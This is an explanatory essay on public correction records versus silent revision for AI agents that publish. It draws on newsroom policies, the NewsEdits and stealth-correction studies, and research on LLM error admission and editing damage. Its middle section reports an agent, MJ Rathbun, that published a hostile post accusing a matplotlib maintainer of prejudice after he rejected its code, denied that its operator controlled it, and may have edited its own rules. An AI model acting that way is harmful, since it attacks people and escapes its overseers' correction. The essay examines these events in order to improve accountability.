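# Should AI agents keep public, permanent records of their corrections?

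## What is a public correction record, and how does it differ from a silent revision?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps with tools, and that can publish, edit or send things itself. Some agents now write for the general public and, like all writers, they sometimes publish false statements. How these are handled depends mostly on the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and can change or stop it. The operator can let the agent make a silent revision, which changes the substance of something already published without any notice that it changed. News editors call this stealth editing, and scientists call it stealth correction. Alternatively, the operator can keep a public correction record, a list open to anyone of the agent's corrections and retractions, each with a link to the statement it concerns.

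Agents that publish are easiest to find in newsrooms. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) cites a database of about 30 outlets worldwide built around AI from the start. At one of them, Italy's Redazione Zero, two agents gather the news each morning, the system selects and writes the stories, and separate AI verifiers can block publication. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but does not approve stories before they are published. Forkast's *Masthead* lists an AI editor, Eleanor, with authority over every decision to publish. Outside news, *We Went Looking for the Agentic Web* (Zinner, 2026) describes an internet radio station where an AI writes the music, does the bookkeeping and posts its decisions in a public logbook.

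### Three ways to fix a wrong number

In an invented example, an agent publishes a weekly briefing on a regional economy. In one issue it swaps two digits and reports unemployment as 4.1%, when the official table it worked from has 1.4%. Over the next few days, a newsletter quotes the figure, an analyst pastes it into a spreadsheet, and another AI system stores the page to use in later answers. Nine days after publication, somebody compares the briefing with the table and spots the mistake.

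The operator can now overwrite the number without saying so, overwrite it and add a note, or leave the original sentence and append a dated correction. Each choice reveals different things to different people. The inspector in the table is anyone judging the agent's reliability, such as an auditor or a prospective subscriber.

| The operator... | A reader who first opens the page on day ten | Someone who copied 4.1% and comes back to check | An inspector |
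|---|---|---|---|
| overwrites silently | sees 1.4%, with no sign it was ever different | sees a mismatch, and cannot tell a copying slip from a changed page | sees a clean page, and needs somebody's saved copy or the operator's private logs to learn more |
| overwrites and adds a note | sees 1.4% and learns that an earlier version was wrong | learns that the mistake began in the briefing and, if the note includes the old figure, which number to replace | learns that there was an error and, if the note has a date, when the fix came, but has only the operator's word for the original wording |
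| leaves it and appends a dated correction | sees 4.1% first, then the correction, if it sits close enough to notice | finds the very sentence they copied, with the right figure attached | can read the original, the correction and both dates, and count the nine days |

Silent revision serves the newcomer on day ten well, giving them the right number without clutter. It disadvantages people who relied on the page earlier and anyone who wants to know how often the agent gets things wrong. In every row of the table, the subscriber who read the briefing on Monday and never returns to it doesn't learn about the correction unless the operator sends them a notice.

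Journalists have mostly settled on different ways of correcting errors in different media. For web pages, the American Press Institute, a US organisation that advises newsrooms, recommends fixing the text and adding a note, labelled as a correction, that gives both the mistake and the right information. The Institute's reason is that if the text isn't fixed, people read a false claim and then a notice contradicting it. For posts on Twitter (now X), it advises leaving the mistaken post up in most cases and correcting it in a reply, which permanently links the correction to the error.

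An operator can keep a clean page and still preserve its full history. The page shows the corrected figure, 1.4%, and a notice links to an entry that preserves the original sentence. Forkast's *Corrections Policy* promises something similar. Small factual fixes get a timestamped line quoting the old and new wording, while errors that affect a key claim get an editor's note at the top, with the original text preserved. The policy alone doesn't show whether the newsroom follows it.

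A correction record that other people and machines are supposed to check against has to include the false figure. If a note says only "unemployment is 1.4%", the newsletter writer who copied the figure can't tell whether the briefing ever contained 4.1%, and someone searching for the false figure won't find the note. Not everyone agrees that a correction should repeat the error. Peggy Ackerman, an editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, told Scolman in *Correcting the record* that good corrections give the right information without restating the wrong. That may suit a casual reader.

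### Corrections, retractions, updates and clarifications

A correction is a dated notice of what was wrong in a published statement and what is right. A retraction warns people to stop relying on an entire work, which stays on record. Forkast reserves retraction for stories whose basic premise turns out to be false, and promises to leave those stories up, marked and explained. If the agent had built its entire briefing around a supposed jump in unemployment to 4.1%, it would need to retract the briefing rather than just correct the figure.

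An update is for facts that changed after publication. If the statistical office revises its figure from 1.4% to 1.5% a month later, a briefing that correctly reported 1.4% needs an update. Deborah Dwyer, who has studied accuracy in journalism and advises newsrooms, told Scolman that people confuse updates with corrections because journalists aim to be accurate when they publish, while audiences expect accuracy when they read. A clarification is for a statement that was true but unclear. Under ScienceAlert's *corrections policy*, clarifications are for reports that are accurate but badly explained or short on detail. The briefing would need one if it gave a rate without mentioning that the rate excludes people under 25.

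These labels matter because they determine what gets counted. Dwyer wants newsrooms to avoid the word "correction" for updates, since readers already think poorly of journalists. The American Press Institute has the opposite concern and insists that a corrected factual error be labeled "correction", never "update" or "note". The two positions are compatible if the test is whether the statement was wrong when it was published, as the 4.1% figure was.

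The error in the briefing case is a typo that nearly triples the reported unemployment rate. ScienceAlert sensibly does not ask for an editor's note when someone fixes a typo, but a rule that exempts small edits has to go by how much they change the meaning, not how many characters they change. In an agent-run newsroom, an AI may make that judgment. Forkast lets its AI editor decide whether a flagged error is factual and whether it is material. The AI editor must bring in the managing editor in certain cases, including when people have widely shared or cited the story.

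### Public, append-only, dated, tamper-evident

A record can have any one of these properties without the others, and descriptions of agent logs often blur them.

A public record is one that anyone can read. An append-only record accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or removed. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures drawn from public sources, is public but not append-only, because its maintainers correct existing entries in place, noting the provenance of the change.

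A record can also be permanent without being public. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a supervising agent that logs every proposal it accepts or declines from the agents beneath it. The log is append-only, meaning entries are never removed, but it is intended for an external auditor and need not be public.

Dates are the easiest property to add or fake. Forkast's notation gives the time of a fix to the minute, but anyone who can edit a web page can normally edit its timestamp. A numbered list without dates would show an inspector that the correction came after the false figure, but not whether it took nine hours or nine days.

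In a tamper-evident record, altering or removing an entry leaves a trace that a checker can detect. This makes it possible to catch an operator who breaks an append-only rule. The operator typically gives outsiders a short cryptographic fingerprint of the log, which stops matching if any entry changes. A company can do this without publishing the log, by giving the fingerprints to its auditor. *Right to History* (2026) argues that the common software frameworks for building agents have rules about what an agent may do but no tamper-evident record to prove what it did.

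Even all four properties do not guarantee that entries are true or that anyone will write them. If nobody logs the 4.1% mistake, a public, append-only, dated, tamper-evident correction record will make it look as if the agent has never been wrong.

### Why an audit trail is something else

The logs that many operators already keep are usually audit trails, private records of what the agent did, meant for the operator or an inspector. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) gives a typical specification for "decision journals" that hold the agent's inputs, reasoning traces, the policies in force, the resulting actions, and any human approvals or overrides. For the briefing, such a journal might show that the agent fetched the right table, read 1.4% and transposed the digits while drafting. An engineer needs that detail to prevent the error from happening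 again. The newsletter writer, who is still quoting 4.1%, never sees the journal and needs only a one-line correction.

Simply publishing the trail would not close the gap. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, observe that a full trace can expose sensitive data, while a compressed summary can omit the evidence someone needs to dispute a decision. They want separate views for separate audiences, all linked to the same action. An affected outsider may need only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the responsible organisation's name and a way to seek correction. A correction record is roughly that outsider's view, limited to published errors.

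Developers seem to have put much more work into the trail of an agent's actions than into ways to reverse or contest them, or at least to have written more about the trail. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37, means of recovering from a wrong action in 2, and a way for someone to contest an action in 1. They chose sources rich in technical detail and could count only what was public, so undisclosed controls may exist. Zinner, who runs a newsletter jointly with an AI agent, had a similar impression after an informal search in August 2026: most of the self-described autonomous operations published no history of their decisions or mistakes.

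### What accountability requires

The usual argument for a correction record is that it makes agents and operators accountable. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but accountability for AI agents and their operators has the same parts: an actor, a forum, evidence about what happened, and possible consequences.

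A correction record supplies the evidence, and it can also supply some of the explanation if its entries include causes. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, promises in its policy to explain in any major correction what led to the error and how its staff learned of it.

A public correction record does not by itself make anyone accountable for an agent's errors. Salmeri told Kahn that the system at Redazione Zero makes the decisions and he bears the consequences, so someone is accountable at that outlet. Other agents may have no such person. In February 2026 an agent published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the maintainer's own account, described the agent at the time as "of unknown ownership". Even if the agent had kept a perfect correction record, there would have been no one to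 question.

A record does not create a forum either. Bovens says transparency is not enough, because it does not guarantee that any particular body will do the scrutinising. Shi and DiFranzo apply his definition of accountability to agents and conclude that a log may serve as evidence in an accountability procedure but is not the procedure itself. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* uses "accountability" more narrowly, to mean an organisation's ability to reconstruct its own agents' decisions and assign responsibility internally. In that usage, the operator is effectively the forum, and outsiders have no standing.

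The strongest argument that a public record does more than supply evidence is that Bovens counts bad publicity, not just fines, as a consequence, and accepts that a journalist can be a forum. Someone who finds forty corrections in a month on an agent's public list can write about them, which nobody outside can do with a private audit trail. But this depends on someone looking and on the operator continuing to publish the list, and an operator who volunteered it can usually stop.

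### Four outcomes to test

Advocates of open corrections tend to promise several benefits at once. The American Press Institute presents them as a way to own up to mistakes, clear up confusion, earn trust and help the truth travel as far as the error did. Any of these can happen without the rest. The briefing's operator might post a prompt correction that hardly any of Monday's readers see, lose the confidence of the few who do, and leave every copy of 4.1% where it was. The evidence therefore has to answer four questions separately:

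1. Admission: when someone finds an error like the 4.1%, does the operator publish a notice at all?
2. Informed readers: do the people who read 4.1% come to know that the figure is 1.4%?
3. Trust: do readers who see the correction trust the agent and its operator more afterwards, or less?
4. An end to the spread: do the newsletter, the spreadsheet and the other AI system drop the false figure, and do new copies stop appearing after day nine?

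## What do AI agents do now when they get something wrong?

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. A technology news site then covered the story and attributed quotations to him that he had never written. Both the agent and the site responded publicly within days, and enough of what they wrote survives to trace what happened after each error was published.

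### The attack and the apology

The programmer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. Like many volunteer projects, it was getting a lot of poor code written with AI, and its maintainers had started to require that every new contribution have a human behind it who understands the code. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, software then about two weeks old that lets people give a language model a personality file and a set of tools and leave it to work on its own.

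Rathbun proposed swapping one function for a faster equivalent in three files, and measured a speed-up of 36%. Shambaugh closed the proposal. He later explained on his blog, The Shamblog, that he had written up the task as practice for newcomers, and that writing it up had taken him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to justify the change, whoever submitted it.

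Within two hours of submitting the code, the agent had searched Shambaugh's past contributions, published a post of about 1,100 words on its own website accusing him of prejudice, hypocrisy and insecurity, and linked to it from the closed proposal. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that the post ignored the context of his decision and presented hallucinated details as truth. The agent also kept a public log of the day, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). There it listed "Made it a permanent public record" among the things it had done, and recorded as a lesson that blog posts "create permanent documentation of bad behavior", meaning Shambaugh's behaviour.

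The agent does admit one mistake in that log. Its first link to the attack had the wrong format, so it deleted the comment and posted it again. A bad link fails as soon as someone tries it. The agent also described Shambaugh's ego and insecurity as established, but no error message appears when a claim about someone's motives is false.

The agent did apologise, in a post dated the same day, *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (Rathbun, 2026), which begins "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer". It admitted that the response was "personal and unfair", and correctly explained that the project had refused the code because it reserves such tasks for human newcomers. But the post is a poor correction because it doesn't name Shambaugh, link to the attack or withdraw any particular claim. Someone who reads only the apology has to work out what was false. A proper correction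 would have said something like: "Our earlier post claimed that Scott Shambaugh rejected the code because he felt threatened. We had no evidence for that, and the project's policy explains the decision."

Accounts differ on whether the attack was taken down. NDTV reported that it was. Shambaugh, writing on The Shamblog after the agent's operator had come forward, says it was still up after the apology, which he takes as a sign that no operator was paying attention. His account is probably right, since he had more reason to check.

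Supporters of permanent records generally want the original left up. In this case, that left the attack and the apology as separate posts, so people could share one without the other. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. His estimate is an impression rather than a count, and some of those commenters may have thought that good code should be accepted whoever writes it.

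### Ars Technica takes its article down

On Friday 13 February the news site Ars Technica ran *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece*, by Edwards and Orland. The story, a copy of which survives on a personal website, attributes to Shambaugh's blog at least two passages that were never in it. Shambaugh reproduced one of them, a warning that what agents publish about people can "become part of a persistent public record" even when it is inaccurate. He said on his blog that he had not written it, and asked the site for a correction and an explanation.

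Ars Technica removed the story within two hours. The retraction notice, reproduced in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026), lists the story's publication at 2:40 pm and its removal at 4:22 pm. It is less clear what readers found in its place over the weekend. MediaPost dates the notice to Friday, but a reporter who tried the link on Sunday got a "page not found" error, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. An Ars staff member had told the site's forum on Friday that the editors had pulled the story and were investigating, according to a message that a commenter copied onto Shambaugh's blog. So the site was not hiding the removal, but someone who followed a link to the story on Sunday morning could easily have missed the news.

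That Sunday the editor in chief, Ken Fisher, published a fuller statement. Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) says that an AI tool generated the quotations and that the source did not say them, and calls this "a serious failure of our standards". The retraction notice says only that the story "did not meet our standards". On The Shamblog, Shambaugh asked the site to restore the full text and give the specific reason for the retraction, because people might conclude that the agent's attack had never happened, and he said some already had.

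There is a decent argument for removing the text. It attributed false quotations to a real person, and more readers might have believed them if it had stayed up. But anyone who now wants to know exactly what Ars got wrong depends on a stranger's copy. Nothing in that copy distinguishes the invented quotations from those taken from the public discussion of the code, so a careful reader has to look each one up.

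The times in the notice have already proved useful, though. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) mistakenly says that the story came down two days after publication, which is when Fisher's note appeared. Anyone can catch the error because Ars recorded both times to the minute.

The reporter, Benj Edwards, explained on his personal Bluesky account how the error happened. He was in bed with a fever and trying out an AI tool meant to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's post. The tool refused because the post described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, got a paraphrase, and mistook it for Shambaugh's own words. He didn't check it against the blog. Searching the page for each quoted sentence would have exposed the problem in under a minute, without AI.

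Edwards also said that he and his colleague had written the article themselves, so this wasn't an agent publishing on its own. The case is still a useful comparison because an AI system produced the false words and a newsroom with established habits had to deal with them.

### Who answered for the errors

At Ars, readers knew whom to blame. Fisher's statement drew more than 1,300 comments. Edwards took full responsibility and cleared his co-author. By the end of the month, the site had fired him. Dupré was the first to report the firing, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Ars closed its review on 27 February, declined to discuss personnel and promised readers a guide to its use of AI. Shambaugh thought the affair showed the reputation system working as it should. That seems mostly right, although firing Edwards, who had worked through a fever,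 does not explain why nobody else checked the quotations.

There was nobody to ask about MJ Rathbun for six days. The agent kept submitting code to other projects and posted a comment disputing that its operator was responsible. It claimed that an operator can do little to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note". This is wrong, since an operator can switch the agent off.

The operator then came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. They had told it to blog often so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages from it. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the angry reaction to the attack, they replied, "you should act more professional". The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before it went up. They said they had switched between models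 from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The Decoder reported that the operator apologised to Shambaugh, who called the apology half-hearted and noted that they never explained why they left the agent running for those six days.

The personality file, as the operator published it, includes instructions to have strong opinions, stop hedging and not "stand down" when the agent is right, which helps explain the agent's manner. The agent must tell the user if it changes the file, but the file has no instruction about what to do when something the agent has published turns out to be false. Because the agent could edit the file, the operator did not know when the line about standing down was added or whether the agent had added it. Shambaugh had asked for a history of the edits, but nobody has produced one.

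It is still unclear who decided to publish the attack. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instruction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that there was never an agent. Some evidence suggests the agent acted alone. The account was active day and night for 59 hours, with the attack coming about eight hours in, and the operator's own writing is full of spelling mistakes that the agent's posts lack. But the operator cannot be verified and could have sent messages at any point in those 59 hours. 404 Media's reporter thought that the public evidence could not even rule out a human pretending to be an AI.

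Readers could have learned from a correction record which claims about Shambaugh were false, but not who chose to make them. To find that out, someone would need the operator's private logs and a reason to believe they were complete. The agent's account has gone quiet since Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. He also asked GitHub, which hosts the account, not to delete it, so that a public record would remain. GitHub and the operator control whether it does.

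### Do models notice their own errors?

Rathbun's apology came after people had complained, and possibly after the operator's nudge about professionalism, so it is weak evidence that an agent will find a mistake by itself.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested how often three small language models take back wrong answers without being prompted. They asked questions that tend to produce wrong answers, such as naming a politician born in New York City. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it in a separate conversation where she was born. If it correctly answered Chicago, it evidently had the information needed to recognize its mistake, and they kept the example. They then inserted the wrong answer as the start of the model's response, let it continue writing, and counted how often it took the answer back. A larger model judged the results and agreed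 with human judges on 77 of 80 examples.

| Model | Wrong answers taken back, birthplace and profession questions | Wrong answers taken back, questions about celebrities' children |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

Between 77% and 99% of the answers that the models withdrew were in fact wrong. But the models rarely withdrew their wrong answers, even though these errors were selected because the models had the knowledge to catch them.

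To find out why, Yang and Jia tested whether the models internally registered the error but failed to mention it. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell right answers from wrong ones on unrelated quiz questions. On the models' own answers, the probe was bad at predicting which were correct but much better at predicting which the model would take back. So when a model wrote a wrong answer, its internal signal usually resembled the signal for a right one, even though the model could contradict that answer in another conversation. Yang and Jia call this signal the model's belief.

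They also showed that the signal helps cause the models to take back answers. Pushing the activations towards "incorrect" at the last word of the answer made the models take back over 70% of all answers in a test set that included correct ones. Pushing the other way brought the rate close to zero. Part of the effect came from whether the model kept writing. Llama normally stopped straight after its answer in 74% of the birthplace and profession cases, but it almost never did when pushed towards "incorrect". Instead it added details, such as where the person was born, which gave it something to check the answer against.

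Simply making models doubt their answers more would make a correction record useless by filling it with withdrawals of true statements. Yang and Jia got better results by training the models on examples of taking back wrong answers and standing by right ones. The behaviour improved on similar questions, largely because the models' internal signal became more accurate.

It's hard to say how much of this applies to today's agents. The models were small, and Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and often interrupt themselves with "wait, no". The percentages in the table are therefore probably too pessimistic for a current agent. The study also can't show whether a second conversation catches most errors, because Yang and Jia discarded every error that the second conversation missed.

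I would expect the underlying problem to survive in some form.

After an agent writes 4.1%, it writes the next sentence as if that figure were true, and nothing in the briefing prompts it to go back to the official table.

### Edits that change more than they should

An agent can also introduce errors into text that was correct, including while fixing something else. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving a model a real document to edit and then having it reverse the edit. In one case, the model had to split a non-profit organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then, in a fresh session, merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect editor would return the original document, so any difference counts as an error and the test needs no answer key.

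They tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields of work, running ten such round trips in a row, or 20 edits. For each field they wrote software to compare the content rather than the wording. In a recipe, listing the ingredients in another order doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers it a lot.

By the end, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models handling it without loss. The damage was mostly a few serious errors scattered through otherwise sound text, which a person skimming the result will miss.

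An agent fixing one figure may do much less damage than losing a quarter of the page, because the tasks were demanding by design and the same three models had lost only 3% to 6% after the first two edits. Newer models also do better. The final score rose across four successive OpenAI models, from 48% for GPT 5 to 60%, 66% and then 72% for GPT 5.4. Giving models tools to read and write files and run code didn't help, and GPT 5.4 did slightly worse with them. However, Laban and colleagues used a basic set-up and say that a better one might change the result.

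For a publisher, this is accidental silent revision. The operator asks the agent to change 4.1% to 1.4%, and the agent rewrites the page and also changes a figure three paragraphs down. Nobody posts a notice about the second change because nobody knows it happened. An old, simple defence is to keep the previous version and have ordinary software list every line that differs. Laban and colleagues could measure the damage only because they had kept the originals. An operator who overwrites pages without saving them has nothing to compare the new version against.

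### Who finds the error

An error reaches a correction record only if someone finds it and someone then agrees to publish it. The evidence on models suggests that failure to find errors may keep more of them out of the record than refusal to publish them, at least where an agent is left to check itself. Most arguments about openness, however, concern publication.

An obvious remedy is to have a second model check the work, and some newsrooms, such as Redazione Zero, already use AI verifiers. A checker probably works better on a narrow question, such as "What rate does the official table give for March?", than on a broad one, such as "Is this briefing accurate?" Yang and Jia's models could often contradict their own earlier answers when asked a narrow factual question in a new conversation. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 judge how much two versions of a document differed in meaning, but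 neither it nor the other general-purpose measures they tried accounted for more than 25% of the variation in the scores from their purpose-built software.

In the February case, Shambaugh spotted the errors both times. He was the subject of both texts, knew what he had and hadn't written, and had hours to spend on a reply the same day. He considers himself unusually well prepared and doubts that the next thousand targets will be. Many errors, such as a false claim that unemployment is 4.1%, aren't about a particular person who would recognise them. Forkast's policy of letting an AI editor rule on flagged errors also depends on someone flagging them.

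Operators are in the best position to look for an agent's errors because they have the logs, the sources and the power to fix the page. Rathbun's operator had all of these but chose to skim the blog. Operators also have a reason not to look very hard, because finding more errors makes the record longer. Suppose two agents each publish 100 false statements in a year. One operator pays for careful checking, finds 60 and discloses them all. The other finds 10 and discloses those. Both operators are honest about what they found, but the second agent appears to have made one-sixth as many errors.

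An inspector can estimate what share of an agent's errors are on its record by checking a random sample of its statements against their sources and counting how many of the errors found are already listed. If a sample of 200 statements has eight errors, and two of those are listed, the record contains roughly a quarter of the agent's errors. An estimate based on eight errors is very rough, and a larger sample takes more work to check, but even a long, honestly kept list of corrections can't provide that estimate on its own.

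## How often are published errors corrected, and how often silently?

Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, asked people who appeared in thousands of newspaper stories whether the stories were accurate, then checked how many of the faulty ones the papers had corrected. They had corrected fewer than 2%, far less than newsrooms' own rules would lead readers to expect.

### What newsrooms promise

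The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, tells its staff to publish an editor's note that points out the error and the fix, and to label it a correction. It also bans softer words. Poynter (2018) quoted a version of the rule that banned "recasts", "fixes", "clarifies" and "changes". *What happens when a mistake is made* (Granite State News Collaborative, 2025) quoted a later version that also banned "minor edits".

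The New York Times requires a correction even if an editor fixes the mistake seconds after publication: "There is no five-second rule". A Times editor quoted in *How to handle online news corrections* said that the paper never changes a fact in an article without appending a note, though it posts nothing for typos or bad grammar. If a story misleads people without containing a false fact, for instance because the reporter never called someone for a response, the Times typically adds an editor's note. These notes can take days or even months to appear, according to CJR, a magazine about journalism.

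In a policy page archived in January 2018, the BBC promises to add a dated note at the end of an article when it corrects a material inaccuracy. It fixes small errors that don't change the meaning, such as a misspelled name, without a note. The Times publishes corrections for misspelled names, and the online magazine Slate reported that it had corrected 269 of them between January and early August of one year. Comparing the two organisations by counting their corrections would mostly measure this difference in rules.

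The policies also differ in how much a reader learns about the old version. The AP's note has to point out the error. *Issuing corrections*, from the US public broadcaster PBS, recommends briefly explaining the mistake and giving the right information. The BBC's note only has to say that there was an amendment or correction, and when, so a reader may never learn what the old version said.

### What newspapers did

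Maier's main audit of corrections covered ten US daily newspapers. According to Slate, researchers clipped 3,600 locally written news and feature stories from the papers, leaving out sport, opinion and reviews. They then asked one main source named in each story, someone with first-hand knowledge of the events, about errors of fact. About 69% replied, reporting 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories, or about half the stories whose sources replied. The papers had published corrections for 23 of the 1,220. The best paper corrected 4.2% of its flawed stories.

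Part of the reason is that few sources complained. Maier writes in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that only about one in ten sources who found an error told the newspaper. Some thought a correction would do little good, and others feared that the paper would retaliate. In an earlier audit of the News & Observer, just 1% of 262 sources who found an error had told the paper, according to WNYC Studios.

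In the ten-paper audit, 130 sources said they had told the newspaper about a mistake, but their complaints led to only four corrections, or 3%. Yet *Our process for online corrections needs serious correcting* (Maier, 2009) cites survey research finding that most American editors and reporters believe a correction "always" follows a detected error. Some editors and reporters may never have seen the complaints. In 2009, the Washington Post's ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few from 2004.

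Maier accepted the sources' claims of error, and people who dislike a story may see errors that an editor would dispute. Most of the errors were also minor, such as a wrong age or job title, so the papers probably corrected serious mistakes more often than 2% of the time. But even if two-thirds of the 1,220 stories had nothing in them worth correcting, the 23 corrections would cover less than 6% of the rest. The larger problem is that the audit can't provide a rate for newsrooms today, because it is nearly twenty years old and at least eight of the ten papers belonged to one company, Knight Ridder.

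Two examples from the same sources show how much a correction count depends on the effort put into finding errors. The Times published about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate's columnist thought the paper had got better at inviting complaints, by email and a toll-free phone line. After National Public Radio adopted a stricter policy on finding and correcting its errors, its corrections page had nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years. The monthly rate rose about twentyfold, surely because of the policy and not because NPR's journalists had become that much more careless.

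### Millions of saved pages

A newspaper editor can't silently revise a printed story, because readers already have their copies, so the editor either prints a correction or does nothing. On the web, editors can also do what the journalist Craig Silverman calls "scrubbing", in which an entire faulty story may disappear without explanation.

Volunteers have been trying to catch silent changes to news articles since at least 2006. They built tools such as NewsSniffer, NewsDiffs and DiffEngine, which collect successive versions of articles so that people can compare them. *NewsEdits* (Spangher, Ren and colleagues, 2022) combined the NewsSniffer and DiffEngine collections into a dataset of 1.2 million articles in 4.6 million versions. It covers 22 news outlets, including the Times, the Washington Post and the AP, from 2006 to 2021.

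Software matched each sentence in one version of a news article with its nearest equivalent in the next, to identify which sentences were edited, added, deleted or moved. Edited sentences made up 17.6% of the total, added ones 6.8% and deleted ones 3.6%. Most of these changes look like ordinary reporting, such as when an outlet publishes a few paragraphs about an earthquake, then adds casualty figures and quotations as they come in. Outlets known for breaking news typically updated an article within two hours.

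Finding the corrections among these changes requires working out why each change was made. For *NewsEdits 2.0*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2024) had journalists label about 9,200 pairs of sentences with the reason for the change. The label "Correction" meant that the new version fixed a factual error in the old one. They trained a model on these examples and ran it over the larger collection. In their table of results, the model labelled 48 of roughly 3.5 million changes as corrections, or about one in 73,000.

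This can't be the true rate, because at nine corrections a day the Times alone would pass 48 in under a week. Spangher and colleagues say that the model's accuracy on the detailed labels was quite low, and that it tended to use common labels in place of rare ones. It labeled more than 600,000 changes as changes of tone, and some of those may well be corrections.

Even with a better model, it would be hard to tell a correction from an update, because the two can look identical on the page. Someone has to check what was true on the day of publication, and neither version contains that information.

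The published tables also don't show how many of the corrections were silent, because neither study labelled correction notices. The underlying data may still contain the notices, since a note at the foot of an article should appear as an added sentence. To estimate the silent share, a researcher could take a sample of changed facts, check which of the originals were wrong, and look for a note accompanying each correction.

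### Scientific papers that change overnight

In March 2024 René Aquarius, a researcher at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, noticed overlapping patterns in a figure in a 2016 study of the blood-brain barrier. He reported them on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers, and one of the study's authors replied that they were checking the original data. A month later the journal's page had a different figure and no notice of the change. Aquarius told the publisher, Elsevier, and the journal issued a formal correction that July. Retraction Watch reported the case in *‘Stealth corrections’*.

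Volunteers who look for problems in published papers have searched for articles that were changed silently. They listed cases they already knew of, checked fellow investigators' social media accounts, and searched PubPeer for phrases such as "no erratum" and "stealth". *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024) reported 131 such articles, published between 2005 and 2024. In 92 of them, the change was to content such as figures, data or text, according to Physics World's *Seen a paper changed without notification*. In the rest, the change was to author lists, ethics and funding statements, or records of how the journal had handled the paper.

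Some of the changes removed traces of AI. *Academ-AI* (2024), which documents undisclosed AI use in academic publishing, describes several papers that contained the phrase "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button, copied along with the text. In one case the publisher deleted the phrase and added a statement that the authors had used AI only for proofreading, but later the statement disappeared too. In another, the publisher added a note that the article had "minor changes" that did not affect its academic content, which readers had to take on trust.

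After the investigators drew attention to the 131 articles, publishers issued formal corrections for five and warnings called expressions of concern for nine. They retracted 11 and restored 17 to their original form. At least 89 received none of these. Restoring an article undoes the silent change but also brings back any error it had fixed, so readers still need a notice.

*Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, February 2026) added 32 articles, bringing the total to 163. The mix was quite different from that of the earlier articles.

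| What changed without notice | First study (131 articles) | February 2026 update (32 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Content: figures, data, text | 92 | 8 |
| Authors, editorial records, ethics or funding statements | 39 | 24 |

These totals are not good evidence of a trend, because they jumped each time somebody noticed a batch of cases. One journal, the Journal of the Balkan Union of Oncology, accounted for 76 of the first 131 cases, and one publisher, MDPI, accounted for 19 of the next 32.

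### How the publishers explained themselves

In 16 of the MDPI cases, the publisher moved articles out of special issues, which are themed collections with their own editors. In all 16, the special issue's editor was also an author of the article. The Directory of Open Access Journals, an index that many journals want to be in, can drop a journal if a special issue's editor co-wrote 25% or more of the articles in that issue. If the editor co-wrote six of 20 articles, moving two of them elsewhere lowers the share from 30% to 22%. Aquarius and colleagues think MDPI moved the articles to avoid being dropped.

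MDPI told Retraction Watch that moving an article doesn't affect the scientific record and therefore needs no public notice. That is reasonable for scientists who rely on the article's findings, since the text is the same, but it is a bad answer for anyone checking whether the journal follows the rules, because the move silently changed what they would check. MDPI also said that it had started to announce non-scientific changes as "minor corrections", and Aquarius and colleagues have found no recent cases of silent moves.

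In its other three cases, MDPI replaced a peer reviewer's name with "anonymous" after investigators had linked the reviewer to a review mill, a group that produces formulaic reviews. MDPI cited European data protection law. The reviewer denied any part in writing the reports. Privacy may be a good reason to remove a name, but a journal can disclose the removal without repeating the name.

Elsevier responded to the first study by saying, "We do not correct articles without a formal notice". The update listed three more Elsevier articles in which someone had silently replaced an image. Journals retracted all three, between four and twelve months after someone spotted the change. In the meantime, other scientists could read and cite the papers with no warning on the page.

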